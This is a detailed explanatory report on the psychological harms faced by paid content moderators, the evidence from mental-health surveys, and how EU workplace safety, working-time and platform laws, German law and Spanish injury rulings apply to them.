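# Labour protections for content moderators: what workplace, platform and AI laws require

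## The work of content moderators and its effects on health

Content moderators review what people post online and decide whether it stays up. They are paid to do this for social networks, video services, marketplaces and dating apps, unlike the volunteers who look after communities on Reddit or Twitch. Some of the material is banal, such as spam, but some shows murder, suicide, the sexual abuse of children or cruelty to animals, and moderators often have to look closely enough to identify which rule it breaks. Many moderators report lasting psychological harm. Several kinds of law might require someone to prevent that harm, depending on details of the job such as who employs the moderator and who sets the pace.

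### How a shift works

Posts enter a moderator's queue when a user reports them or software flags them, according to *Occupational Safety and Health Risks of Online Content Review Work*, a case study by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency. The moderator checks each post against the platform's written rules, labels any violation, and removes the post or leaves it up. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, put the time for a decision at roughly 10 to 30 seconds. At that speed, a moderator working eight hours without a pause would make between 960 and 2,880 decisions.

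Software tracks moderators' performance throughout the shift. A quota sets how many items a moderator should finish in an hour or a day, an accuracy score measures how often their decisions match a benchmark, and a utilisation rate measures how much of the shift they spend active in the system. Researchers call this algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign work, monitor workers or judge their performance. It can lead moderators to try to appear active when they have nothing to review. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a TikTok moderator who would finish the hour's 20 reported videos and then keep refreshing an empty queue, because a low utilisation rate brought a message from management.

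*The People Behind the Screens*, a 2025 report by UNI Global Union, contains the harshest accounts of the pace. The international federation of service unions surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty workers in six countries. Many said they played videos at double or triple speed. A moderator in Tunisia said the daily target had more than doubled in a year and could only be met by skipping meals and toilet breaks. Some companies made moderators who misjudged a video rewatch it until they judged it correctly. People who agree to talk to a union are not a random sample, so the interviews are good evidence that these practices exist but not of how common they are.

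Pay tied to productivity also undermines safeguards for moderators. Many of the moderators whom UNI Global Union interviewed earned up to half their income from productivity bonuses, so taking breaks could reduce their pay. Moderators switched off the tool that blurs violent images because it made their labels less precise and lowered their scores. Two others could opt out of the worst content, but then received few or no tasks and were not paid for the time without work.

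### Who employs moderators

EU-OSHA, following the researcher Sarah Roberts, lists four settings where moderators work: platforms' in-house teams, small specialist firms, call centres and websites that sell tasks piece by piece. Large platforms tend to keep a small team in-house and send most routine reviewing elsewhere, mainly to outsourcing companies such as Accenture, Concentrix, Telus Digital and Teleperformance.

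An outsourcing company signs the moderator's contract, but according to UNI Global Union, the platform largely decides the training, review rules, software and performance metrics. The platform is not responsible for every bad practice, however. A TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that the platform stressed wellness during training, but that the outsourcing company ignored it on the job.

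A moderator's right to stay in the country can also depend on the employer. Outsourcing companies in Kenya, Ghana and Tunisia hire many of their moderators from abroad, and several of the moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed had kept working after their permits expired. One feared every police officer he passed. Moderators in that position cannot easily complain or resign.

Access to a doctor varies with a worker's contract. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a 2025 paper on the mental health of people who test AI systems, mentions a contract worker who asked full-time colleagues to help pay for a psychiatrist's appointment because her insurance did not cover it.

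Self-employed reviewers on task websites have the least support. They usually work at home and alone, and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known such site, a task pays a dollar or less. EU-OSHA cites a worker who opened what looked like an ordinary photo-tagging job and found stills from Islamic State videos. These sites also use data workers, who label, rate or filter material for training or testing AI systems. The two jobs overlap. In Kenya, the outsourcing company Sama moderated Facebook, and its workers also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which used the labels to make ChatGPT safer.

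### What AI decides and what is left for people

Software already makes most moderation decisions. On Facebook and Instagram, its share is above 90 percent, according to EU-OSHA, which draws on the platforms' transparency reports. But the total number of decisions is so large that, until recently, the rest still required thousands of people.

In 2026 language models began to take over the remainder. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would soon cut back on outside contractors. By June the models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review that year, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The News International's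 *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reported that the company aimed to pass 90 percent for some formats by the end of the year.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size and that Meta's moderation AI misread nuance, particularly outside English (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, since average performance can improve while results in smaller languages get worse.

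The effect of AI on moderators' health depends on which items still reach a person. Meta plans to keep people for high-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police, and to give the AI "repetitive reviews of graphic content". If it does, moderators should see less gore. UNI Global Union expects the opposite, because people get the cases that the software cannot settle and someone still has to label disturbing material to train it. The union also argued that AI transforms moderation jobs without eliminating them, a claim that has not held up at Meta. Its worry about the mix of work is more plausible, because a smaller workforce could be left with more distressing cases. The surveys of moderators' health described below all predate Meta's announcement, so they cannot show which prediction is right.

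There is no official count of moderators. According to EU-OSHA, labour force surveys have no separate code for the occupation, and neither Eurostat nor the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, publishes a figure. Chains of subcontractors make moderators even harder to count, and the large platforms are reluctant to disclose their numbers. Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet* gives about 15,000 moderators for Meta and 40,000 for TikTok. Those estimates link to an explainer from May 2024, before Meta's cuts and TikTok's job losses in London.

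### The evidence of harm

Psychologists use the term secondary traumatic stress for trauma symptoms that come from seeing or hearing about harm done to others. They first studied it in police officers, social workers and people in similar jobs. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, a 2023 interview study by Spence and colleagues, found cynicism, anxiety and detachment among moderators and likened their exposure to that of emergency workers. Under American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to horrific material on a screen can count towards a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only if the exposure is part of the person's work.

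It is much less certain how many moderators suffer such harm. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies and little agreement on what they should measure. Several of the studies use the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about the past week, with each item scored from 0 to 4. A total of 10 or below is in the healthy or low range, and 25 or above indicates severe distress.

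Spence and colleagues ran the first of these surveys, an anonymous online questionnaire, and reported the results in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. They found that 34.6 percent of respondents scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and that distress rose with the frequency of exposure. But the researchers could not tell who had received the link. Traumatised moderators may have been more willing to respond, and some respondents may never have been moderators.

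So Spence and DeMarco repeated the exercise inside one international entertainment company, where 160 of about 200 moderators responded. Of these, 24.4 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range (the paper's abstract gives "over a quarter", which is slightly too high), and a third reached the level that clinicians associate with depression. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The 80 percent response rate largely resolves the concern about who chose to take part. But the result covers only one employer, where the work was probably relatively mild, because 44 percent of respondents saw distressing content less than once a month or never, and the company ran a wellbeing service designed for moderators.

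Abdelkadir and colleagues found much higher distress among moderators in Africa. They surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 countries, nearly all of whom had reviewed content for TikTok or Meta through outsourcing companies. On the CORE-10, 55 percent scored in the top two bands, "moderate-to-severe" and "severe". Spence and DeMarco's 24.4 percent also includes people with moderate distress, so comparing the percentages understates the gap between the two studies. The average scores were 21.9 in Africa and 10.7 at the entertainment company.

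Abdelkadir and colleagues treat the entertainment company's moderators as a global baseline and attribute much of the difference to working conditions and weak government policy in Africa. Their interviews partly support this explanation. Recruiters had described the job as customer service or translation, and moderators believed that counsellors passed what they said to managers. But a single company is a weak basis for a global comparison, and exposure also differed. About two-thirds of the African respondents saw distressing content several times a day, while only 29 percent of the comparison group saw it daily. The groups therefore differed in exposure, employer and method of recruitment as well as region, and nobody can separate the effects of these factors with these data.

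The figures for individual platforms need similar care. The top two bands included 78 percent of former Meta moderators and a reported 47 percent of TikTok moderators. The TikTok figure matches former moderators alone (16 of 34); including the 44 current ones lowers it to 38 percent. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators for fear that taking part would bring them under scrutiny, so the direct comparison of former and current moderators, in which former moderators fared worse, covers only TikTok. Losing the job may explain some of that difference, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not.

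Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used diagnostic interviews as well as questionnaires. They first surveyed 166 moderators reached through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26 percent scored above the threshold for probable PTSD and 48.5 percent above the one for depression. In the Seattle area, trained interviewers then assessed 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers in person. Five of the 19 moderators crossed the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in one. They also found a current mood disorder in three moderators and in none of the comparison group.

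A sample of nineteen people is very small, but the drop from five to one is a good reason not to treat questionnaire percentages, including the very high ones from Africa, as diagnoses.

Most of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning they survey each person once. They cannot show whether distress began before or after the job, and none tested people before they started moderating. Surveys of current staff also miss people who left because the work made them ill. Abdelkadir and colleagues reached former moderators, but through moderators' own online groups, which may attract the worst affected. Non-disclosure agreements may have kept others away, so the results could overstate or understate the harm. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, published in December 2025, followed moderators for 18 months, but all were using a tailored psychological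 programme.

The best argument for a causal link is that moderators exposed to distressing material more often reported more distress, in both Spence surveys and the African one. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of hours per day. They suspect this is because most of their respondents spent about four hours or less on distressing material, so their hours varied little.

### Duty-holders and three kinds of law

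A moderator who sues over an injury generally has to show that the work caused it, and a survey cannot show this for an individual. Preventive law requires less proof, because it obliges the duty-holder, the person or company with the legal obligation, to deal with a hazard before anyone falls ill. For moderators, these hazards are mostly psychosocial risks, meaning risks to health from the content, organisation or social conditions of work.

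One moderator in UNI Global Union's report works evenings in Portugal, where some workers handle three or four times as much content as others because the evening shift has more posts and fewer people. When the moderator complained, they were told that the company puts its good workers on evenings for that reason. Disturbing posts, uneven workloads and managers who dismiss complaints are all psychosocial risks.

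Workplace safety law binds the employer, which here is the outsourcing company and not the platform, even if the platform's targets create much of the pressure. The EU's Framework Directive of 1989 makes employers responsible for workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", which EU-OSHA takes to include mental health. The employer must carry out a risk assessment, which means identifying the hazards, judging how serious they are and choosing measures to prevent harm. In Portugal, the assessment would have to cover the evening rota as well as the videos.

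Platform and AI laws bind the companies that provide the online service or the AI system, and legislators wrote them mainly to protect users. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions how they moderate content, including their use of human review. This tells users that people take part in moderation decisions, but it does not lighten the moderators' work.

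Laws on digital labour platforms apply to businesses that use automated systems to organise paid work requested by a client, such as task websites. A social network does not become a digital labour platform merely by having moderators. If the Portuguese moderator left the outsourcing company and reviewed the same videos through a task website, the website could have duties under these laws. An EU directive of 2024 requires digital labour platforms to evaluate the risks, including psychosocial risks, that their automated monitoring and decision-making pose to platform workers. That term covers only people in an employment relationship, so the duty would not extend to a moderator who is genuinely self-employed.

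## European workplace safety law: general duties applied to moderation

Moderators with an employment contract in the EU get most of their legal protection from *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), which lawyers usually call the Framework Directive. It applies to all sectors, public and private, with exceptions for some work in the armed forces, the police and civil protection. It sets out a method for preventing harm that each employer must apply to the hazards of its own work, but it does not mention content moderation.

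A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law and provide "adequate controls and supervision". A moderator in Lisbon therefore relies on Portuguese law and complains to the Portuguese inspectorate. National law may give workers more protection than the directive does, but not less.

### Who owes duties to whom

The directive defines a worker as "any person employed by an employer", and an employer as whoever has an employment relationship with the worker and responsibility for the business. It does not cover self-employed people because they have no employer to carry the duties. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia run by EU-OSHA, lists them among the directive's exemptions. National law sometimes fills part of the gap, but according to EU-OSHA, many member states cover freelance reviewers on task websites only partially or not at all. The current legal framework also does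 not ensure that self-employed reviewers who fall ill can get their psychological harm recognised as work-related.

For an outsourced moderator, the employer is the outsourcing company. The platform has duties under the directive only where the two companies share a workplace. If the outsourced moderators work in the platform's offices, both companies must coordinate their safety measures and tell each other about the risks. The platform must also make sure that the moderators have received proper instructions.

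More often, moderators work in the contractor's building and use the platform's software. A lawyer could argue that they also work in the platform's "undertaking", a word the directive uses alongside "establishment". But the duty to cooperate applies to companies that "share a work place", and a shared review tool is not obviously a workplace.

An outsourcing company has a weak defence if it argues that it cannot change a quota or tool that belongs to its client. Member states may limit an employer's responsibility for "unusual and unforeseeable circumstances" beyond its control, but a target that the company accepted in a contract is foreseeable.

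### Why mental health counts

The Framework Directive (*Council Directive 89/391/EEC*) does not name mental health but arguably covers it, because the employer's duty extends to "every aspect related to the work". The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, also state that its provisions apply "to all risks", and they mention chemical, physical and biological agents only as examples. The directive's principles of prevention mention the organisation of work, social relationships, monotony and a fixed pace, which affect the mind at least as much as the body.

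EU officials accept this interpretation. In April 2026, a representative of the European Commission, the EU's executive, told members of the European Parliament that the directive "covers all occupational risks", Agence Europe reported. However, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026) describes the coverage as indirect and dependent on interpretation, and finds that no EU instrument sets requirements for preventing psychosocial risks for all workers.

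The two positions are compatible. An outsourcing company that left traumatic videos out of its risk assessment would breach the general duty, but an inspector would have no EU rule for judging whether an assessment that covered them was good enough.

### The principles of prevention

Article 6 of the directive lists nine principles that employers must follow when they choose protective measures. In order, with an example of how each could apply to moderation, they are:

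1. Avoid risks. Software can remove an exact copy of a video that a moderator has already judged, so that nobody has to watch it again.
2. Evaluate the risks that cannot be avoided. The employer finds out which queues contain disturbing material, how much of it there is and who receives it.
3. Combat risks at source. If a shortage of evening staff causes overload, the employer changes the rota.
4. Adapt the work to the individual, in particular to relieve monotony and "work at a predetermined work-rate". An hourly quota is a predetermined work-rate.
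5. Adapt to technical progress. When a better blurring tool appears, the employer considers using it.
6. Replace the dangerous with the non-dangerous or less dangerous. A silent, blurred still can stand in for a video with sound.
7. Develop a coherent overall policy that covers technology, the organisation of work, working conditions and social relationships. A blurring tool achieves little if the bonus scheme penalises people who use it.
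8. Give collective protection priority over individual protection. A limit for the whole team comes before resilience training for each member.
9. Give workers appropriate instructions.

The wording of the list sets some priorities, but its order is not a strict ranking. Technical progress, for instance, does not automatically outrank collective protection. Avoidance does come first, because employers evaluate only the risks they cannot avoid, and the eighth principle expressly puts collective measures ahead of individual ones. OSHwiki also describes eliminating risks at source as the priority.

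The seventh principle is relevant to the moderators in UNI Global Union's report who turned off blurring because it lowered their scores. Workers have a duty not to disconnect safety devices arbitrarily, but this does not reduce the employer's responsibility, and here the employer's scoring gave them the reason to switch the tool off. EU-OSHA advises companies to use technical and organisational measures to stop workers from bypassing safeguards in order to earn more or finish faster.

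### Assessment, training, consultation and health checks

Every employer must have a risk assessment that covers "groups of workers exposed to particular risks". At a moderation company, that would include moderators who review content involving child abuse or suicide. The employer must also adjust its safety measures when circumstances change, for example when software takes over the easy cases and leaves moderators with a higher share of distressing content.

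EU-OSHA recommends using validated mental health scales in the assessment and following up on the results. These scales can show that one queue is worse than another, but they are less reliable for diagnosing individuals, as the Seattle interviews showed.

The employer must also keep a list of workplace accidents that leave someone unfit for work for more than three days. This list is a poor way to detect harm from moderation, because an illness that builds up over a year of reviewing content does not look like an accident. A company with many sick moderators could therefore have no accidents on its list.

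Employers must tell workers about the risks of each type of job and the measures against them. They must also train workers when they start, when they change jobs and when new technology is introduced. Moving a moderator from spam to a terrorism queue should therefore trigger new training, at least where the move amounts to a change of job. The training must take place during working hours and at no cost to the worker. These duties begin with employment, so they do not clearly oblige a recruiter to describe the content to an applicant who has not yet signed a contract.

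Employers must consult workers or their representatives on all questions of safety and health, including the health consequences of new technology. They must consult in advance on any measure that may substantially affect health. A new quota system or an AI tool that changes which content reaches moderators would normally require consultation. Safety representatives may see the risk assessment and propose changes, but the directive gives them no veto.

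Workers who consider their employer's measures inadequate may appeal to the national safety authority. This right matters in moderation because companies commonly require non-disclosure agreements, which EU-OSHA notes keep moderators from talking about their conditions and the effects on their health. An agreement that stopped a moderator from going to the authority would be hard to reconcile with the directive.

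Member states must also arrange health surveillance (regular checks suited to the risks of the job) for workers who want it. The public health system may provide the checks, and national law determines what they include. The checks are not treatment, and the directive does not mention counselling, so any duty to provide counselling has to come from the general obligation to take "the measures necessary" to protect health. Where counselling is one of those measures, it must be free to the worker.

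A moderator might also rely on the right to leave a workstation without being penalised in the face of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". This right suits sudden hazards such as fire better than moderation, where much of the harm accumulates over months. A moderator who walked away from a video would have to argue that this particular video posed an immediate danger.

### Screens and working hours

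The European Union's *Council Directive 90/270/EEC* (1990), known as the Display Screen Equipment Directive, sets more specific rules for screen work. It covers employees who habitually use a screen for a significant part of their normal work, as nearly all employed moderators do. Employers must analyse each workstation for risks to eyesight, physical problems and "problems of mental stress", and then remedy what they find. The directive refers to the mind more explicitly than the Framework Directive does, but this duty concerns the workstation, and it is debatable whether it extends to the content on the screen.

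The directive also requires employers to interrupt daily screen work with breaks or changes of activity that reduce "the workload at the display screen", but it does not fix their length or frequency. Switching from violent videos to spam would give a moderator some relief from distressing material but would not satisfy this rule, because the moderator would still be working at the screen. The argument for rotating people between queues therefore has to be based on the Framework Directive.

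An annex covering software bars employers from using any "quantitative or qualitative checking facility" without the workers' knowledge. This prohibits covert measurement of speed or accuracy, but a company may still track every decision if it tells the moderators. The annex also requires systems to display information at a pace adapted to their users, which could help a moderator who has to play videos at triple speed. But the annex applies only as far as the inherent requirements of the task allow, so an employer could claim that moderation requires speed. It would then have to explain why the task itself, and not its own target, made triple speed necessary.

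The directive gives screen workers a right to an eye test before they start, at regular intervals afterwards and whenever they have visual difficulties that the work may have caused. It does not give them an equivalent right to a psychological assessment.

The European Union's *Directive 2003/88/EC* (2003), the Working Time Directive, gives workers a right to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, and normally to an uninterrupted 35 hours each week. Their working time may not exceed an average of 48 hours a week, including overtime, and national law may set an averaging period of up to four months. Individuals can agree to work longer, according to Parlementaire Monitor, a Dutch site that follows parliamentary affairs. A shift of more than six hours must include a break, but collective agreements or national law set its length.

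Night workers whose jobs involve "heavy physical or mental strain" have a stricter limit of eight hours' work in any 24-hour period that includes night work. National law or collective agreements decide which jobs qualify, so the limit covers moderators only where those laws or agreements classify their work that way. Night workers also have a right to free, confidential health assessments. If they develop health problems connected with working at night, their employer must move them to suitable day work whenever possible.

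These protections don't cover many late shifts. Under the directive's main definition, a night worker is someone who normally works at least three hours of their daily working time during night time. If national law starts the night at 10 p.m., a moderator who finishes at midnight works only two night hours. National rules can also classify people as night workers by the share of their annual hours that falls at night, and each country sets that share.

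When an employer organises work according to a pattern, it must take account of the need to relieve monotony and a fixed work-rate for all employees, especially through breaks. This repeats the principle in the Framework Directive without adding a maximum rate.

### No limit for traumatic material

An employer can comply with every limit on working time and still assign a moderator eight hours of beheading videos, because the limits apply to the hours worked regardless of what the moderator sees.

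EU law sets no numerical limit on exposure to traumatic material, whether in minutes, items or share of a moderator's queue. It does set limits for some other hazards. A directive on noise caps a worker's average exposure over an eight-hour day at 87 decibels, after allowing for ear protection, and requires employers to take some precautions from 80 decibels. For many dangerous chemicals, the law sets a maximum concentration in the air. An inspector can take a reading and compare it with the limit.

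There is a reasonable scientific explanation for the lack of a legal limit on moderators' exposure to disturbing content. Decibels measure noise the same way in any factory, but two videos with the same label can affect people very differently. The surveys of moderators link more frequent exposure to more distress, but they do not identify a safe amount. A limit of, say, 60 minutes could reassure an employer even though a single video watched within that time could injure someone.

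But the EU does regulate other hazards that have no known safe level of exposure. For example, it limits asbestos fibres in workplace air, which reduces the risk but may not remove it. EU-OSHA recommends similar limits for moderators, capping their exposure to the most burdensome content per hour, day or week, but its advice does not bind employers.

### A worked risk assessment

Without a legal limit, everything depends on the employer's assessment. The figures in this example are invented.

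An outsourcing company has 20 moderators who review reported videos. Each spends seven hours of an eight-hour shift in the queue and handles 150 videos an hour, or one every 24 seconds. One in five is graphic, so each moderator reviews 210 graphic videos per shift out of 1,050. If every video takes the same time, that is 84 minutes of graphic material a day. The company pays a bonus for reaching 150 videos an hour and offers each moderator a 45-minute counselling session every two weeks.

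The assessment should identify the videos as a hazard, along with the pace and the bonus, which discourage people from pausing. It should also check how the work is distributed. The team receives 4,200 graphic videos a day, an average of 210 per person, but five people on the evening shift could be seeing 400 each.

The company then looks for risks it can avoid. Suppose that 40 percent of the graphic videos are copies of ones the team has already judged. Matching software can remove these 1,680 videos, which cuts the number per moderator to 126 and frees about 34 minutes of each shift. If the company fills that time with more videos from the same queue, the number rises to about 137, so the assessment has to cover how the company uses the saved time.

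Next, the company can make the remaining material less dangerous by showing a blurred, silent still before the video. If moderators can decide a third of the graphic cases from the still, each watches 84 graphic videos in full.

Finally, the company can slow the pace. With a target of 120 videos an hour, the team needs 23 moderators for the remaining 19,320 videos, and each watches about 73 graphic videos in full. The time spent on graphic videos rises slightly, because each decision takes 30 seconds instead of 24. The slower pace is meant to relieve time pressure, and the company should drop the speed bonus for the same reason.

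| Measures in place (each row keeps those above it) | Graphic videos watched in full, per moderator per shift | Minutes spent on them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counselling only | 210 | 84 |
| Software removes known copies | 126 | 50 |
| Blurred still comes first | 84 | 34 |
| Target of 120 an hour, three more moderators | 73 | 37 |

Counselling alone does not satisfy the directive because it leaves the 210 videos, the pace and the bonus unchanged. It is an individual measure that helps only after the moderator has seen the material. A company that relied on it would still expose moderators to 84 copies a day that nobody needed to watch. The company also cannot pass its responsibility to an outside counselling firm, because an employer that brings in external safety services remains responsible.

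Counselling still belongs in the plan, because viewing 73 graphic videos a day could harm someone. EU-OSHA recommends round-the-clock access to professional support, kept separate from performance reviews and disciplinary procedures, with follow-up after the contract ends. It also recommends letting moderators skip or reassign particularly disturbing items without penalty.

The company might accept the software and refuse to hire three more people. Under the recitals of *Council Directive 89/391/EEC*, safety should not give way to "purely economic considerations", but recitals only guide interpretation and do not create duties. An inspector would have a strong case against a company that ignored available matching software, but would find it much harder to prove that the law required a limit of 120 videos an hour rather than 130.

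### Germany's more explicit rule

German law makes clear that an employer's risk assessment must cover mental health. The Arbeitsschutzgesetz, Germany's workplace safety act, requires employers to arrange work so that it endangers physical and psychological health as little as possible. Section 5 (German text in gesetze.legal's *§ 5 ArbSchG*) requires them to assess working conditions to determine which protective measures are necessary. According to LASI, a committee of Germany's state labour inspectorates, parliament added psychological load to the hazards listed in that section in 2013, and several ordinances later addressed it too.

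Before 2013, employers had to infer the duty from more detailed regulations, such as the one on screen work, according to *Definitionen und Hintergrund* from the German business publisher Haufe. Intentional or negligent breaches of the act can lead to fines and, in serious cases, prison.

Section 5 is useful for moderators because it requires employers to assess each type of activity and lets them rely on a single assessment only where conditions are similar. A company with one queue for counterfeit handbags and another for child abuse could hardly claim that a single assessment of "office work" covered both. But section 5 sets no maximum for psychological load, so the hypothetical company above would be as uncertain about its hourly target in Berlin as elsewhere in the EU.

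German employees can also elect a works council, which represents them within the company and has more power than the directive's right to consultation provides. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement on health protection rules where the law leaves a choice of measures, and before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

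For moderators, this could open break rules, queue rotation and productivity dashboards to negotiation. However, the council negotiates with the employer. Moderators employed directly by TikTok would negotiate with the company that sets the targets, while those at an outsourcing company would negotiate with a contractor that may have to consult its client.

### Proposals for a new EU law

Few countries are as explicit. The European Parliamentary Research Service lists Belgium, Sweden and Finland as having statutory rules on psychosocial risks, whereas Ireland relies on non-binding guidance. On 6 October 2026 the European Parliament voted 413 to 210, with 29 abstentions, to request EU legislation to prevent these risks, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks* (2026). The vote does not change the law, because the Commission has to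 write any proposal. The Commission has three months to respond.

An earlier draft of Parliament's report would have affected moderation companies directly. According to Paulic of Agence Europe, it called for action plans to reduce excessive workload, work intensity and monotony. It also required employers to assess psychosocial risks before introducing surveillance or digital management technology, a description that fits software counting moderators' decisions and idle minutes.

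Parliament softened the text before adopting it. *Parliament Has Spoken* (Williams Jimenez, 2026) reports that the final version asks for an impact assessment before any proposal and drops a presumption that workers' health problems are work-related. That presumption could have helped moderators who fall ill and have to prove the cause.

Employers' organisations oppose a dedicated directive. They argue that the existing framework needs better enforcement and guidance, and that mandatory plans and reports would add costs without good evidence of better mental health. For moderation, they are partly right about the framework, since its general principles already rule out relying on counselling alone. But it gives inspectors little to check an employer's choices against. Williams Jimenez, who supports legislation, cites two Commission peer reviews in which some member states considered general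 duties insufficient for psychosocial risks. The reviews also found that legislation needs enforcement, so governments would still have to improve enforcement if a new directive were adopted.

Any change to EU law would most likely come through the Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission has promised for the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) announced in July a second consultation of unions and employers, which covered psychosocial hazards and ran until 28 September. Agence Europe reported that one option is to require employers to assess these risks explicitly. This would bring EU law closer to what Germany has had since 2013. The Commission is also revising the directives on workplaces and display screens. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the screen revision aims to adapt the rules to remote and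 hybrid work. The Act was still unpublished on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters to demand a strong version, according to the construction workers' federation EFBWW.

The part of the Act on subcontracting may matter more to outsourced moderators than the part on stress. The Commission also consulted on transparency, liability and enforcement in subcontracting chains. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) suggests that the Commission could consider liability schemes for specific sectors. Its examples of sectors where subcontracting is prone to abuse are construction, logistics, transport and agriculture, but not content moderation. If new liability rules applied only to those sectors, the outsourcing company would still carry the duty for targets that the platform sets.

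## Injury claims by moderators in Spain and Ireland

A moderator who has fallen ill has two main ways to seek money. One is to ask the social security system to recognise the illness as a work injury, which brings benefits without proof that anyone was at fault. A moderator in Barcelona has won this recognition. The other is to sue the outsourcing company, the platform or both for negligence. In Dublin, about 30 people have sued over work for Facebook, and no court appears to have decided yet whether the job injured any of them.

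### Benefits without fault, damages with it

In a negligence claim, the moderator must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. A moderator who succeeds receives damages for suffering and lost earnings, which can far exceed social security benefits.

A moderator may develop PTSD even if the outsourcing company blurs violent images, rotates its staff and sets a moderate pace. A work-injury scheme can still pay in that case, because the only test is whether the work made the person ill. A negligence claim would probably fail, because the company took reasonable care.

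Spain's scheme sets a stricter test of causation than negligence law does. Its closed list of occupational diseases includes no illness caused by psychosocial risks, as the labour law professor Igartua Miró (2024) explains in *Síndrome de burnout de moderador de contenidos en línea*. A mental illness therefore has to qualify as an "accident at work", even if it developed over months, and the worker must prove that the job was its only cause. Igartua Miró objects that most mental illnesses have several causes. A negligence claim does not require the breach to be the only cause, so a moderator with a history of depression could lose in Spain and still have an arguable case in Ireland.

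Under Spanish law, the authorities can also increase a worker's benefits by 30 to 50 percent if missing safety measures contributed to a work injury. The employer pays this surcharge and cannot insure against it.

### The Barcelona ruling

CCC Barcelona Digital Services, a subsidiary of Telus, reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for Meta. In September 2018 it hired a man of about 21 and later moved him to its "high priority" queue, which contained beheadings, torture, suicides and self-mutilation. He had to watch each scene in full, several times, to make sure he had applied the right rule. In May 2019 he began 21 months of sick leave with panic attacks, difficulty swallowing and an intense fear of death.

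Spain's social security institute initially attributed the moderator's sick leave to ordinary illness. In August 2020 the moderator asked it to reclassify the leave, and in June 2022 it declared that the leave resulted from an accident at work. CCC sued to overturn that decision. On 12 January 2024 Judge Jesús Fuertes rejected the company's claim in *Sentencia Nº 13/2024* (2024) of the Juzgado de lo Social nº 28 de Barcelona, a labour court of first instance. The ruling was the first in which a Spanish court attributed a moderator's sick leave to the job, according to the moderator's lawyer, Francesc Feliu, quoted in Reuters's *Spanish court rules Facebook moderator suffered work-related mental trauma* (2024).

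The company's medical expert made three arguments against a link with the work:

- The moderator had worked for almost nine months before he fell ill. (The dates in the judgment make it seven and a half.)
- He had needed psychological help at 16, and a medical note from February 2019 mentioned a history of anxiety with agoraphobia.
- The company had 22 workplace accidents in 2019, all of them knocks, falls or strains.

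The third argument is weak because accident lists capture such illnesses poorly. The second is more serious, but the note dates from more than four months after he started the job, so it doesn't establish when the anxiety began.

The moderator's expert, a forensic psychiatrist, found no psychiatric illness before the job, diagnosed PTSD and called the work the sole cause. Judge Fuertes accepted this, reasoning that such videos could cause such a disorder and that nothing in the evidence pointed to a cause outside work. The company had not suggested one in its claim. He also found, based partly on the company's own risk assessments, that the risk came from the pace, the workload and the need to hide emotions as well as from the videos.

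Igartua Miró welcomes the judge's refusal to treat an earlier visit to a psychologist as a competing cause. But the judge barely discussed the February 2019 note, and a higher court could give it more weight. Telus told Reuters it would appeal. The appeal would go to the Catalan High Court, but no ruling on it appears to be public.

Recognition alone brings little extra sick pay. Spain pays 75 percent of a worker's reference wage almost from the start of leave after a work accident. For ordinary illness it normally pays nothing for three days, then 60 percent until day 20 and 75 percent after that. Over a leave of 21 months, the difference comes to about five days' wages. Recognition matters more as a step towards the surcharge and compensation. The moderator waited 22 months for the institute's decision and another 19 for the judgment, and Igartua Miró warns that such delays could discourage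 other workers from applying.

### What the labour inspectors found

The labour inspectorate began investigating the company in 2021, according to *Spain recognition as an occupational injury of stress*, a summary by Eurogip, a French body that studies occupational injuries. In May 2022 the inspectors reported that the moderator's illness was work-related. They proposed a fine for a serious infringement of the rules on risk assessment and prevention, and a surcharge on his benefits if the authorities recognised his leave as a work injury.

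The Juzgado de lo Social nº 28 found that CCC carried out its first psychosocial risk assessment in September 2020, almost two years after it hired the moderator and 16 months after he went on leave. The court also found that the company trained him for the job about four months after he started and never offered him a health check. Before hiring him, CCC had tested his English, Portuguese, logic and knowledge of Portuguese politics.

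The company told the inspectors that work in the high-priority queue was voluntary, that sensitive material made up only 5 percent of what moderators viewed, and that psychologists were available around the clock. If the 5 percent is an average for the whole site, it is poor evidence about the queue with the worst videos. Under the general duties of European safety law, counselling does not replace prevention.

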